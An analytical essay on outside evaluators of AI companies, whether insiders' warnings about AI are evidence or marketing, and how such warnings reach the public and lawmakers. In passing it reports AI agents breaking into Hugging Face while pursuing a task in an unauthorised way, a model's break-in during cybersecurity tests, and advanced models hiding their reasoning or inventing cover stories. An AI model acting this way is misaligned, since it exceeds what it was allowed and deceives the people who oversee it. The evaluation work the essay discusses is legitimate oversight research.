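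METR added that it would have been less confident about Opus 4.6 if the model had not already been in public use for weeks without a major incident. A reviewer working before the release would not have had that reassurance. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), the fourth break-in during its cybersecurity tests happened in January and involved an early version of Opus 4.6. Anthropic overlooked it until August, so METR could not have known about it. METR was assessing the released model, and one break-in doesn't make a catastrophe likely, but METR was right to suspect undiscovered misbehaviour.

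Two reviews of Anthropic's August risk report had similar results. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) call their *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* relatively lightweight, because they worked only from the company's internal version of the report. Mowshowitz sums up their review as questioning the methodology but affirming that risk is low.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) drew on much more unpublished data. METR agreed that the models Anthropic had in mid-July posed little catastrophic risk, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold. This disagreement matters because an early warning is supposed to come while the risk is still low, so a company could correctly judge the risk to be low and still fail to notice that its models had crossed the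 threshold.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to giving outside evaluators ongoing "employee-like" access. Sam Altman then promised the same at OpenAI, but the arrangements that followed were quite different.

Anthropic announced in October that it was giving this access to six METR staff. Under the terms quoted in Sizov's Ukrainian news report *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників* (2026), the six have company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors, and the company encourages employees to talk to them as they would to colleagues. According to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), the company is also working with SecureBio and Accenture as evaluators, and is in early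 discussions with several others, including Hugging Face.

OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, published in November, announced agreements with four organisations. Each has a specific task:

- Apollo Research will study whether OpenAI's models try to subvert human control. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) lists four questions: whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens during internal use, and whether a model's reasoning would give it away.
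- METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, including failures that the company's own tests and monitors may have missed.
- Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory, will examine how well OpenAI's internal tests detect deception, manipulation and reward gaming.
- Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of neural networks, will help to monitor and debug training. Its findings are mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, though it will publish some of them.

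The table compares METR's terms at Anthropic with two of the OpenAI agreements. The details come from Sizov, Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*, and Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* (2026), which quotes Apollo Research's terms.

| | METR at Anthropic | Apollo Research at OpenAI | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team | Six people | Six people for four months | Staff whom OpenAI approves, for six weeks |
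| Access | Close to that of Anthropic's own risk assessors | Selected models, training data, test results and monitoring systems | A handful of models, selected internal tests and many transcripts |
| What the company can redact | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | Confidential information, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable | Intellectual property and other non-public information |
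| Other limits on publication | Anthropic has no veto | Nothing from talks with employees unless OpenAI attests to it or Apollo Research can establish it independently | No results about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

All three evaluators can tell the public about the redactions, or at least how the redactions affected their conclusions. Transluce will also report which requests for further access OpenAI turned down.

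Money seems to be less of a problem for AI evaluators than for financial auditors, who are paid by the companies they audit. Transluce is taking no payment from OpenAI, which will cover only computing and other practical costs. METR tested Mythos 5.2 under an unpaid agreement. Anthropic says evaluators should not own shares in the company they assess or depend on it financially.

OpenAI's pilot does not fulfil Altman's promise. Transluce says its access is not comparable to an employee's, and NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) also describes the pilot as much more restrictive. Mowshowitz agrees but is glad the pilot exists, since nobody forced OpenAI to do it and the evaluators are credible. Transluce and OpenAI plan to follow it with a more complete assessment in early 2027.

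The ban on publishing results about internal-only models is a serious limit, because those are the models that have most alarmed employees. Transluce will have access to at least one internal-only model. Its complete findings will go to the OpenAI Foundation board's Safety and Security Committee, so someone outside the company's management will see them, but the public won't.

Anthropic's terms are clearly better on paper. They also improve on METR's earlier arrangement, under which Anthropic could have vetoed the review by Jurkovic and colleagues. Anthropic didn't veto or redact any of it, but reviewers who know that a company can block their work may soften it without being asked.

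Anthropic redacted most of the key evidence from METR's November assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, on the grounds that the evidence could help other developers move faster. It had the right to redact any non-public information, which is much broader than the categories for redaction it had announced three weeks earlier. METR could still publish its main conclusions and a table of which important evidence it could and could not discuss. But it said that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations, so readers have to trust METR's judgement on points where another expert might have disagreed.

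### How independent are the evaluators?

Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, answers no. METR disclosed that some of its staff had "strong social ties" to employees of AI companies, and that it worked from a research centre that also hosted some of those employees. Gyges points out that an accountant who lived with or dated the people they audited would normally have a conflict of interest, and thinks METR would probably have to withdraw under the same standard. Gyges also thinks METR has too few staff for the job and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away.

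The evaluators' lack of authority seems the most damaging objection. Anthropic compares its arrangement with METR to the examiners whom regulators station inside large banks. But a bank can't dismiss its examiners, and a regulator can order the bank to change its practices. METR can publish a critical report, but Anthropic decides how to respond.

Some critics worry about the evaluators' beliefs instead. Curi (2026) reports in *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that critics have attacked some of them for close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI catastrophes. A long-standing fear of AI might make an evaluator too quick to see danger, whereas friendships with a company's staff might make the same evaluator too lenient.

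Commercial ties can be even closer. Mowshowitz cites a report in The Information that OpenAI considered buying Goodfire for more than $5 billion and that Goodfire turned it down. Mowshowitz thinks Goodfire's role looks a lot like contract work. Such work may be a good way to make OpenAI's models safer, but it is a weaker reason to believe OpenAI's claims about them.

An evaluator that hopes to be invited back also has a reason to be tactful. METR's willingness to say that Anthropic may have crossed a threshold is good evidence that this incentive hasn't silenced it. But METR also agreed that the risk was low, so the disagreement probably did Anthropic little harm. We don't yet know what would happen if METR thought a model was too dangerous to release and Anthropic wanted to release it anyway.

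Evaluators inside a company also need its employees to speak freely. That may be difficult at OpenAI, which dismissed three safety researchers in October. One of them said the company gave the way he communicated with METR as the reason for his dismissal.

Cotra (2026), who works at METR but was writing in a personal capacity, proposes a partial remedy in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*. Evaluators would publish as much of their evidence as possible. Outsiders would still have to trust that the evaluators weren't lying, but they could form their own view of the difficult scientific questions. They could also tell which evaluators were competent, which would make it harder for a company to choose an overly friendly one. METR came fairly close to this in its report on the Hugging Face break-in, where it explained its methods but left out its prompts and code.

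Cotra also doubts that evaluators can verify much yet, because companies' claims about losing control of AI are too vague to prove or disprove and the methods for measuring the risk are unsettled. Huo (2026) reports similar questions about the state of the science in *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe*. Irene Solaiman, the policy chief of Hugging Face, says in EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) that expertise and repeatable tests matter as well as access. Without a good test for hidden misalignment, an evaluator working inside a company can detect it little better than the company can.

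It is harder to say whether outside review makes the public more trusting. Americans trust independent experts more than AI companies to make decisions about AI, but they may not be more likely to believe a particular claim because METR reviewed it. Researchers could test this by showing people the same safety claim with no review, with a favourable review, and with a review that accepts the conclusion but criticises the argument. They should also test a false claim, because a reviewer's name could make people believe that too.

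### The White House accord

Outside checking is about to become more common. In September 2026, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which includes a pledge to work with independent external auditors or evaluators. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX had agreed to hire outside auditors and form internal safety teams by 31 December.

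The accord is voluntary, so a company that missed the deadline would be breaking a public promise but not a law. The pledge may also be easy to keep. OpenAI says its November agreements fulfill its commitments under the accord. Mowshowitz thinks this is plausibly true, even though the agreements fall short of what Altman promised. If it is true, a company can satisfy the accord with a pilot lasting a few weeks or months, on terms it negotiated itself.

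The auditors may also have to start work before they know what standards to apply, because the minimum standards for companies' internal controls are not due until 31 January 2027, a month after the deadline for hiring the auditors.

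## Are insiders' warnings evidence of danger or a form of marketing?

Insiders' warnings can be both evidence of danger and marketing. A company may profit from the belief that its product is dangerously powerful, and the product may still be dangerous. A warning deserves more weight if the speaker would probably have kept quiet without good reason, for example because speaking up meant losing a job or shares. So a resignation that costs someone money is better evidence than a chief executive's essay. Anthropic's recent decision to delay training its next model falls somewhere in between.

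### The argument that alarm sells AI

Lee Vinsel, who teaches science, technology and society at Virginia Tech, introduced the term "criti-hype" in a 2021 essay, *You're Doing It Wrong*. Vinsel criticised academics, journalists and filmmakers who accepted companies' boasts and made them sound frightening. If a technology company claims that its adverts can control what people buy, a critic who warns about mind control is repeating the sales pitch instead of checking whether the adverts work. Vice's *Big Tech Wants You to Think AI Will Kill Us All* applies the idea to AI and says that people predict ruin "when they're selling something".

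In *The AI Con* (2025), the linguist Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna argue that people who promise an AI utopia and people who predict AI doom have much in common, because both believe that machines are about to become extraordinarily powerful. On this view, a company that warns that its software might end humanity is also telling investors how powerful the software is. Meanwhile, the harm that AI already does gets less attention. Their examples in a 2023 *Scientific American* essay included wrongful arrests, surveillance, defamation and fake pornography. Hanna is a former insider who worked on Google's AI ethics team until 2022.

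Companies have warned of harms that mostly did not occur. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, an early language model, because people might misuse it to produce fake news and spam. It released the full version that November, having seen no strong evidence of misuse. The caution may have been reasonable, but it also brought a lot of publicity to a model whose output often became incoherent within a page.

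Bender and Hanna are persuasive about incentives, but the claim that AI's power is mostly hype has become hard to defend. When OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, they harmed a real company by pursuing a task in a way nobody had authorised. People who warn of AI doom fear this kind of failure on a larger scale, so it's hard to separate present harms from feared future ones.

There is also some evidence against the claim that warnings of catastrophe distract people from AI's immediate harms. In three experiments published in *PNAS* in 2025, Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi showed news headlines about AI to 10,800 people. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophe, but no less worried about immediate harms. Legislators may be more easily distracted, because they have time for only a few bills.

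### The argument that alarm captures regulation

In October 2025 David Sacks, then the White House's adviser on AI and cryptocurrency, accused Anthropic of "running a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". Regulatory capture is when an industry bends regulation to its own benefit. The investor Marc Andreessen had made a similar accusation in *Why AI Will Save the World* (2023), borrowing an old comparison from economics between Baptists and bootleggers. Baptists supported laws against selling alcohol because they thought drinking was wrong, while bootleggers supported them because the laws removed legal competition. Andreessen thinks some AI executives are like the bootleggers and support regulation because it would protect them from competitors.

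A large developer could plausibly gain from a new rule even if the rule did nothing for safety. If the rule cost every developer $5 million a year, a company with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.01% of it on compliance, while a startup with $10 million would spend half.

SB 53, a California law that Anthropic supported in 2025, doesn't fit this argument very well. Its heaviest duties apply only to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which means Anthropic and its main competitors, not startups. Sacks and Andreessen are also technology investors, and light regulation would suit many of the companies that people like them invest in.

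A year later, critics were accusing Anthropic of wanting rules that were too weak. After Politico published a draft federal bill that the company had been circulating in Congress, Hashim (2026) argued in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* that business interests seemed to have won out over safety. Hashim thought the draft might make it legally harder than it is now to stop the release of a dangerous model. The head of Anthropic's federal affairs team replied that the draft didn't include everything the company wanted and that the company would revise the part overriding state laws. Mowshowitz (2026) still objected in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. The draft would have required the government to go to court to block a model, and Mowshowitz thought the government should be able to block it first and argue afterwards.

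If proposing either strict or weak rules counts as evidence of regulatory capture, almost nothing Anthropic proposes could count against the charge. More useful questions are who would pay for a particular rule and whether it would reduce the danger. A company's profit from a rule doesn't show that its warnings are wrong, just as bootleggers' profits from restrictions on alcohol didn't show that Baptists were wrong to see it as harmful.

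### Did the stock market listing give Anthropic a motive?

In September 2026, about two months before Anthropic sold shares to the public, its chief executive called for the whole industry to slow down. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) acknowledged accusations of hype, "doomerism" and regulatory capture against the company, but wrote that it had tried to put "prudence over profit". In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives make AI more dangerous, but points out that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the listing, and concludes that nobody should rely on the industry to restrain itself.

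The listing can matter even if Amodei is sincere. In *The Depth-Psychology of Dario's Precalculatedly Abortive "AI Slowdown"*, Goertzel (2026) examines Amodei's call partly in terms of self-deception. The same motivated judgement can also distort a company's safety tests.

It is less clear that alarm would have raised the share price. Some investors may be drawn to a product that sounds dangerously powerful, and an industry-wide slowdown could help today's leaders stay ahead. But investors in a fast-growing company are largely paying for future growth, which a slowdown would reduce.

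The warning about "existential risks" in Anthropic's share prospectus is very weak evidence of either danger or marketing. US law requires companies to tell investors about serious risks, and shareholders may sue if they don't. Anthropic's lawyers would probably have wanted such a warning whether or not its executives believed it.

### How much should a warning change your mind?

A warning is evidence of danger only if people are more likely to give it when the danger is real. Suppose you start out thinking there is a 10% chance that a new AI system is seriously dangerous. Imagine 1,000 systems like it, of which 100 are dangerous. If executives give a cheap warning about 80% of the dangerous ones and 40% of the safe ones, they will warn about 80 dangerous systems and 360 safe ones. The chance that a system they warn about is dangerous is then:

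80 / (80 + 360) ≈ 18%

Now suppose that an employee with inside knowledge would resign and give up shares over 20% of the dangerous systems, but only 2% of the safe ones. That makes 20 dangerous systems and 18 safe ones:

20 / (20 + 18) ≈ 53%

The cheap warning was twice as likely if the danger was real, and the costly one was ten times as likely.

 

The numbers are only illustrative, since nobody has measured how often insiders warn about systems that turn out to be safe. They also apply to a single warning, and several warnings are harder to combine:

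| Evidence | Chance of danger, starting from 10% |
|---|---|
| One cheap warning | 18% |
| Five cheap warnings from independent witnesses | 78% |
| Five cheap warnings that all repeat one person's evidence | 18% |
| One costly warning | 53% |

Colleagues at an AI company usually fall between the second and third rows. They read the same internal documents, talk to each other and often shared an outlook before they were hired. According to Nolan, most of Anthropic's early employees came from the AI safety community. When Evan Hubinger publicly agreed with Jacob Coxon about the danger, his agreement was some evidence of it, but much weaker evidence than the same opinion from someone who had reached it independently.

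The size of a company also affects how much we can learn from a resignation. Suppose each employee has a 1 in 100 chance of resigning with a public warning if the company's systems are dangerous, and a 1 in 1,000 chance if they are not. At a company with 5,000 employees, we would expect about 50 such resignations in the first case and five in the second. At least one is almost certain in both, so we would learn very little from hearing that somebody had resigned. We would need to know how many people had resigned, and how many had seen the same evidence and stayed.

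### Warnings that cost something

Some insiders, including Coxon and Daniel Kokotajlo, were willing to give up valuable shares. People who resign may gain attention or a new career in advocacy, and Coxon spoke at a protest outside Anthropic's headquarters on the day of the listing. But it seems unlikely that either acted for the money.

The agreement not to criticise OpenAI, which Kokotajlo refused to sign, is also some evidence against the theory that insiders' warnings are marketing. A company that profited from its researchers' fears would have little reason to pay them to keep quiet. It might still welcome warnings that its technology is powerful but not warnings that its managers are reckless, because the former are better for business.

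The marketing theory doesn't explain the warnings of contract raters who tell their families to avoid chatbots. They are calling the product weak, which doesn't help the company sell it, and they could lose work for saying so. Their complaints are largely about the present harms that Bender and Hanna want people to notice, though raters who want better pay do have a reason to describe their working conditions as bad.

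Sincere insiders can still be wrong. Suppose insiders honestly judged 90% of dangerous systems and 60% of safe ones to be dangerous. A warning we knew to be sincere would then raise the probability of danger from 10% to only about 14%. The 53% in the example therefore assumes that insiders are fairly good judges of danger as well as honest.

### Nathan Calvin's list and Dario Amodei's

Companies can also back up their warnings at some cost to themselves. In October Nathan Calvin, the AI policy advocate who criticised Anthropic's letter to Congress, argued that the company often did the opposite. Mowshowitz reproduces Calvin's nine examples. Four were about growth and faster research:

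- a team to design Anthropic's own chips
- deals for $500 billion worth of computing power
- heavy use of computing power to speed up AI research
- Claude "leading" 26% of AI development tasks

Calvin also objected that Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause unilaterally and had written a weaker compliance framework with no binding rules on internal use of its models. The remaining examples were the letter to Congress, the leaked bill, and a comment that "you can't do safety from second place".

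In reply, Amodei welcomed the scrutiny and agreed that Anthropic could have handled the letter, the comment and the bill better. He called the first four items ordinary business that predated his call for a slowdown, and defended the changes to the company's safety rules as necessary for flexibility. He then listed decisions that had been costly. *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026) highlights two of them: a four-month delay to Mythos and a refusal to sell to firms under Chinese control.

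Amodei accepted that a critic could find an ulterior motive for each decision. The motives in this table are possibilities, not findings:

| Decision | Likely cost to Anthropic | Another possible motive |
|---|---|---|
| Supporting SB 53 | Political goodwill, when AI regulation was unpopular | Influence over rules it would have to follow |
| Strict filters on biology requests | Customers with legitimate requests | Avoiding lawsuits and scandal |
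| Holding back Mythos | Four months of sales | Publicity for a powerful model |
| Refusing Chinese-controlled customers | Sales | Favour with US officials |
| Giving a 5% stock contribution to a public benefit fund | Possibly tens of billions of dollars | Reputation |

Mowshowitz accepts that these decisions were expensive and doesn't think any was a nefarious scheme, but suspects that other considerations left Anthropic little choice in several cases. That seems fair. A company that cared only about profit might have made some of these choices, but it is hard to believe it would have made all of them.

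Amodei's answer is weakest on the use of AI to speed up AI research. Anthropic was not breaking its word when it began doing this, because it began before September, but that does not explain why it should continue. The abandoned pause commitment also matters more than its place on a list of nine suggests, because the most important question about Anthropic is whether it would stop if stopping became very expensive. Its past sacrifices are some evidence that it would, but none was nearly as large.

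### What a six-week delay is worth

On 30 November Amodei announced a new sacrifice, a delay of at least six weeks, from November to January, in pretraining Anthropic's next model (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). According to the explanation quoted in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026), the company wanted time to improve the model's alignment and the security around its weights, the numbers that make up a trained model and that a thief would need to copy. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. He called six weeks "very substantial" because leading American companies are rarely more than a few months ahead of one another.

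The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, thinks Anthropic's six-week delay of one training run will make little difference to when dangerous AI arrives. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, reports that the group's forecasting model gives a median postponement of two to three days, about 5% to 7% of the six weeks, though the group thinks this is slightly too low. The postponement is shorter than the delay mainly because Anthropic has not stopped its research. Its staff can keep improving their methods before the run, so the next model may be better when they train it.

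Anthropic will wait six weeks to start training, which the forecasters expect to delay dangerous capabilities by two to three days. For judging whether Amodei means what he says, what Anthropic gives up matters more than how much everyone else benefits. But the forecast is relevant to that too, because if research continues almost as before, Anthropic may lose some sales without losing much of its lead. Outsiders also can't tell whether the model would have been ready to train in November, and if engineers needed the delay anyway, Anthropic would give up nothing by waiting. METR's staff inside Anthropic might be able to check this.

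The delay could also have benefits that the forecast doesn't cover. If Anthropic uses the six weeks to protect its next model from theft, the delay could be well worth it even if dangerous capabilities arrive on the same day as they would have without it.

Anthropic's other new commitment is to wait 14 days, as an experiment, before using a new frontier model to help develop better ones. This sounds like a smaller step but may do more. The forecasters estimate that waiting this long with each new model throughout the period of rapid progress would delay the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four weeks. They want a much longer slowdown, starting with a pause in AI research as soon as possible, so they have some reason to find Anthropic's steps inadequate. But they praised the waiting period, which suggests they don't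 dismiss everything the company does.

The delay was good publicity for Anthropic, and several news reports covered it, including ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026). But the announcement came 11 days after Anthropic's shares began trading, too late to help sell them in the offering. On balance, the delay is stronger evidence of sincerity than another essay would have been, but much weaker than a resignation that costs someone most of their wealth.

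### Insiders' reassurances deserve the same test

People who say AI is safe, or that companies should build it faster, often have something to gain too. Slashdot's *Anthropic Commits to Independent AI Evaluators, Wants Slower Development* (2026) quotes a Guardian report on a September conference where Amodei repeated his call for a slowdown. Nvidia's chief executive argued against it, saying, "Run as fast as you can." Nvidia sells the chips used to train AI, so a slowdown could cost it a lot of money. Anyone who discounts Amodei's warning because Anthropic was about to sell shares should discount Nvidia's advice for the same reason.

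The same arithmetic applies to reassurances. If insiders are twice as likely to give a reassurance when a system is safe, hearing one should lower a 10% chance of danger to about 5%. But employees who doubt that a system is safe may risk their jobs by saying so. If nearly everyone at a company would call its system safe whatever they thought, their reassurance would barely change the 10% estimate.

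Amodei offers reassurance as well as warnings. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), he writes that "with the right choices" people can make the risks of AI very small, and that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe it couldn't build AI safely. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (2026), Mowshowitz complains that Amodei asserts this without arguing for it, and thinks he has to, because Anthropic's strategy would make no sense otherwise. Lifland and colleagues at the AI Futures Project think that making the risks that small would require many years of slowdown and probably an agreement with China. Amodei's reassurance needs better evidence than his word because it is what allows Anthropic to keep going, whereas his warning at least calls for something that could slow the company down.

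A company could make its reassurances more believable by accepting a penalty if they turned out to be false. Amodei takes a small step in this direction in his second essay, where he opposes any weakening of AI companies' existing legal liability, even for those that comply with new safety laws. Supporting the current rules requires fairly little sacrifice. A company would be more convincing if it agreed in advance to pay for any serious harm its models caused, even if no one could prove it had been careless.

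## How do insiders' doubts reach public debate and law?

Most people hear about insiders' doubts from journalists, often through second- or third-hand accounts that misstate who is speaking or how many insiders agree. Some insiders reach the public more directly, by signing open letters, resigning publicly, giving interviews or testifying to legislators. Experiments suggest that warnings of catastrophe make people slightly more worried about it, and that a real incident may persuade people more than a famous person does. Politicians also notice the warnings, but it is hard to show that any of them has changed a law, and even harder to show an effect on an election.

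### The 2023 statement on extinction

On 30 May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, an American nonprofit, published a 22-word statement. Its signatories said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI" should be a global priority, like preventing pandemics and nuclear war. The center's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic among them, along with academics such as Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio. Meta's leaders did not sign.

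The statement didn't call for any particular policy, which made it easier for people who disagreed about remedies to sign but gave legislators no proposal to vote on. According to DW's *Top AI executives warn of 'risk of extinction'* (2023), the organisers mainly wanted to open up discussion and make such concerns easier to voice. They probably succeeded, since Time described the statement as the most unified yet from the industry's leaders on existential risk.

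Its effect on policy is less clear. Eight days after the statement, the British government announced the first global summit on AI safety, held at Bletchley Park that November. But Prime Minister Rishi Sunak had met the same three chief executives six days before the statement came out, so private conversations may have mattered more. Trippenbach and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, see little strong evidence that the statement and similar warnings increased public interest in regulating AI.

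A 2025 statement listed by the Future of Life Institute, another nonprofit, goes further and calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it is safe and the public strongly supports it. Its more than 134,000 signatures are better evidence of public support than of what insiders know.

### The 2024 "Right to Warn" letter

In June 2024 thirteen current and former employees of AI companies published a letter about their own freedom to speak. Hilton, Kokotajlo and colleagues (2024), in *A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, argued that companies knew a great deal about their systems' risks that they had little obligation to share. Employees could tell the public, but confidentiality agreements stopped them. The letter asked companies to make four commitments:

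- not to forbid criticism about risks, or punish it by taking away money that employees had already earned
- to set up an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation
- to let staff raise concerns publicly as long as they protected trade secrets
- not to retaliate against people who disclosed confidential information about risks after other channels had failed

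The signatories qualified the last request by accepting that employees should try the anonymous channel first, once an adequate one existed.

Eleven signatories were current or former employees of OpenAI, and two were current or former employees of Google DeepMind. Of the five who still worked at either company, only Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind signed by name. The other four, all at OpenAI, signed anonymously, which fits their complaint about retaliation but makes it hard for outsiders to judge what they had seen.

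OpenAI retreated from its agreements banning criticism before the letter appeared, so the letter did not cause the retreat. Sayidali, Ganz and Koch (2026), in *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*, attribute it to press coverage of Daniel Kokotajlo's refusal to sign such an agreement. In its case study *Right to Warn & Daniel Kokotajlo*, AIWI, an organisation that supports AI whistleblowers, also describes the letter as growing out of that episode.

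The letter may have helped its signatories be heard. In September 2024 one of them, William Saunders, testified to a US Senate subcommittee that for long periods hundreds of OpenAI engineers could have stolen the company's most advanced models. Testimony has an advantage over an open letter because senators can ask the witness what he saw. Progress inside the companies was slower, and in July 2025 more than 30 organisations and experts were still asking AI companies to publish their whistleblowing policies, in a campaign announced by the German whistleblowers' group Whistleblower-Netzwerk (2025).

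### How retelling changes a warning

When an insider speaks to a reporter, other outlets usually rewrite the story, and small changes can make it seem to support a different claim. The Guardian's interviews with a dozen AI raters in November 2025 were mostly about mistakes and working conditions. SlashGear's *AI Can Be A Dangerous Tool* retells them fairly well. It explains that the interviewees were employed to train AI and mentions their short deadlines and lack of medical expertise. But it opens by asking whether people who know more about AI trust it less, which a dozen interviews can't answer.

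The website WebProNews changed the story much more by attributing the warnings to engineers at top laboratories. A rater who tells relatives to avoid chatbots may be thinking of hurried fact-checking. Readers who believe the same advice came from a laboratory engineer will probably assume that the engineer has seen something alarming in an unreleased model, and so mistake a doubt about reliability for a doubt about safety.

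Mills' Axios report, about employees who fear their companies' strongest models, changed in other ways. Raw Story's *Horror spreads as AI staffers secretly terrified new models 'too dangerous'* (2026) appeared about five hours after the Axios report.

| | Axios | Raw Story |
|---|---|---|
| Headline | Employees sound alarm over models "too powerful to ever release" | Staff are "secretly terrified" of models "too dangerous to release" |
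| Whether anyone can fix the problem | Some insiders think so, while others want to stop training | Mentions only those who want to stop training |
| Models that conceal their reasoning | The most advanced have "shown patterns" of hiding it entirely or inventing a cover story | They have "at times" concealed it or given misleading explanations |

Leaving out the optimists matters most, because it makes a disagreement among employees look like a consensus. Insiders who think the problem is fixable presumably don't think the models are too powerful "to ever release". The headline also adds terror to a story that was mostly about doubt and disagreement. But retelling doesn't always exaggerate. Raw Story's description of concealed reasoning is milder than the original, and Axios' own headline was stronger than its article.

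Raw Story quoted members of Congress who had already commented. Greg Casar, a Democratic representative from Texas, wrote that Americans "deserve to hear directly from these employees". Brian Schatz, a Democratic senator from Hawaii, objected to leaving the issue until next year, given that "the alarm is nearly universal". Schatz may have meant alarm about AI in general, but readers of a story about AI staff could easily conclude that nearly all the staff were alarmed. Mills had written only "many" and given no proportion.

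### Do warnings change people's minds?

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) provides the best evidence on the effects of warnings of catastrophe. Its three experiments, run between February and June 2024, randomly assigned participants in the United States and Britain to one of four groups. Three groups each read five headlines with short summaries on one of three topics: AI's existential risks, its immediate harms or its benefits. The fourth group read no headlines. The researchers had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of the New York Times so that differences in writing wouldn't affect the results.

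The table gives the effect of the headlines about existential risk on people's average ratings.

| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability of causing existential harm (1–5) | +0.28 | not measured | +0.25 |
| AI's capability of causing immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18 | not measured | +0.12 |
| Likelihood of immediate harms (1–10) | not measured | +0.36 | +0.07 |
| Impact of immediate harms if they occurred (1–10) | not measured | −0.42 | +0.11 |

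The effects on existential risk are fairly small. An increase of 0.28 is about the same as one reader in four moving up by a point and the rest not moving. The fall of 0.42 in Study 2 is the only result that supports the idea that talk of catastrophe distracts people from present harms, and it did not recur in Study 3, which was larger.

Some of these results may be due to chance, because the researchers registered 69 hypotheses in advance. Even if none of the effects were real, three or four tests would on average look significant at the 5% level. After a correction for this, both increases for existential harm and the 0.18 increase for immediate harm remained significant, but the 0.42 fall narrowly missed significance.

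The experiments don't show whether talk of catastrophe diverts research funding, as the review *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out. They also don't show whether it matters who gives the warning, because Hoes and Gilardi varied the message and not the speaker.

#### Who gives the warning

Engagious, a message-testing firm, had focus groups of conservatives and liberals turn a dial to show their reactions to a script (*Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests*, 2026). In July 2026 the script cited warnings from Elon Musk, Sam Altman and Dario Amodei. Liberals found these warnings fairly convincing, but conservatives did not.

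In August the firm replaced the executives in its script with an account of the Hugging Face break-in. Engagious reports a "sizable persuasive effect", and participants who had not heard of the incident were often horrified. But the firm gives no effect sizes, and it also changed other parts of the script, for example by acknowledging that the risks sound like science fiction. The groups suggest that an incident may persuade people who distrust the executives, but groups that small and loosely controlled can't establish it.

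Participants had supported all six proposed policies in July whether or not they worried about catastrophe. Someone can want the government to test AI because they worry about jobs or children, so support for regulation is poor evidence that insiders' fears have reached the public.

Two other studies vary the speaker. The Institute for Family Studies' *The artificial politics of artificial intelligence* tested quotations on American voters. 60% agreed with Pope Leo XIV, 44% with Senator Josh Hawley, and the fewest with the investor Marc Andreessen. But each man was making a different point, and the Pope's request that AI's builders "cultivate moral discernment" is hard to oppose whoever makes it.

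*Data for: Who Defines the Risks of Artificial Intelligence?* (Zhang, 2026) describes an experiment with a better design. In April 2026, 635 Chinese adults each looked for 40 seconds at a mock social media post about an AI risk. The post came from one of six sources, including scientists, governments and AI companies, and described either a visible or an invisible risk. Zhang has released the data and a description of the design, but no results. With about 106 people per source, a comparison of two sources would have an 80% chance of detecting a difference of about 0.4 standard deviations, but only about a 30% chance of detecting one half that size. The sources don't include an employee who has just resigned, so the experiment can't show whether a warning is more persuasive when the person giving it has given something up to do so.

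#### From worry to action

People can worry about a risk without acting on it. A British trial by the Social Change Lab, described in the LessWrong post *Extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, randomly assigned 3,467 adults to read about different harms from AI and measured their willingness to act. Environmental harm scored 100, job losses 58 and human extinction 14, the lowest of all. These scores seem to be relative to the most motivating harm, not percentages of people willing to act. Anger was the only emotion that predicted action.

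This result is compatible with Hoes and Gilardi's. Reading about extinction might make people more worried without giving them anything obvious to do, whereas someone angry about a planned data centre can go to a meeting. The post's author wants campaigners to lead with concrete harms, which is reasonable if they need public pressure. That doesn't mean insiders who fear extinction should stop talking about it.

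Most of these studies measure reactions on the same day. King's College London's *Study points to opportunity for governments to work with public* describes an experiment in which expert commentary still affected people's opinions days later. Sceptics became more supportive of governments' use of AI after reading about its benefits. Reading about risks such as racial bias also had an effect. Experts' views can therefore have some lasting influence, at least on a subject where many people haven't made up their minds.

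### Which insiders does the law protect?

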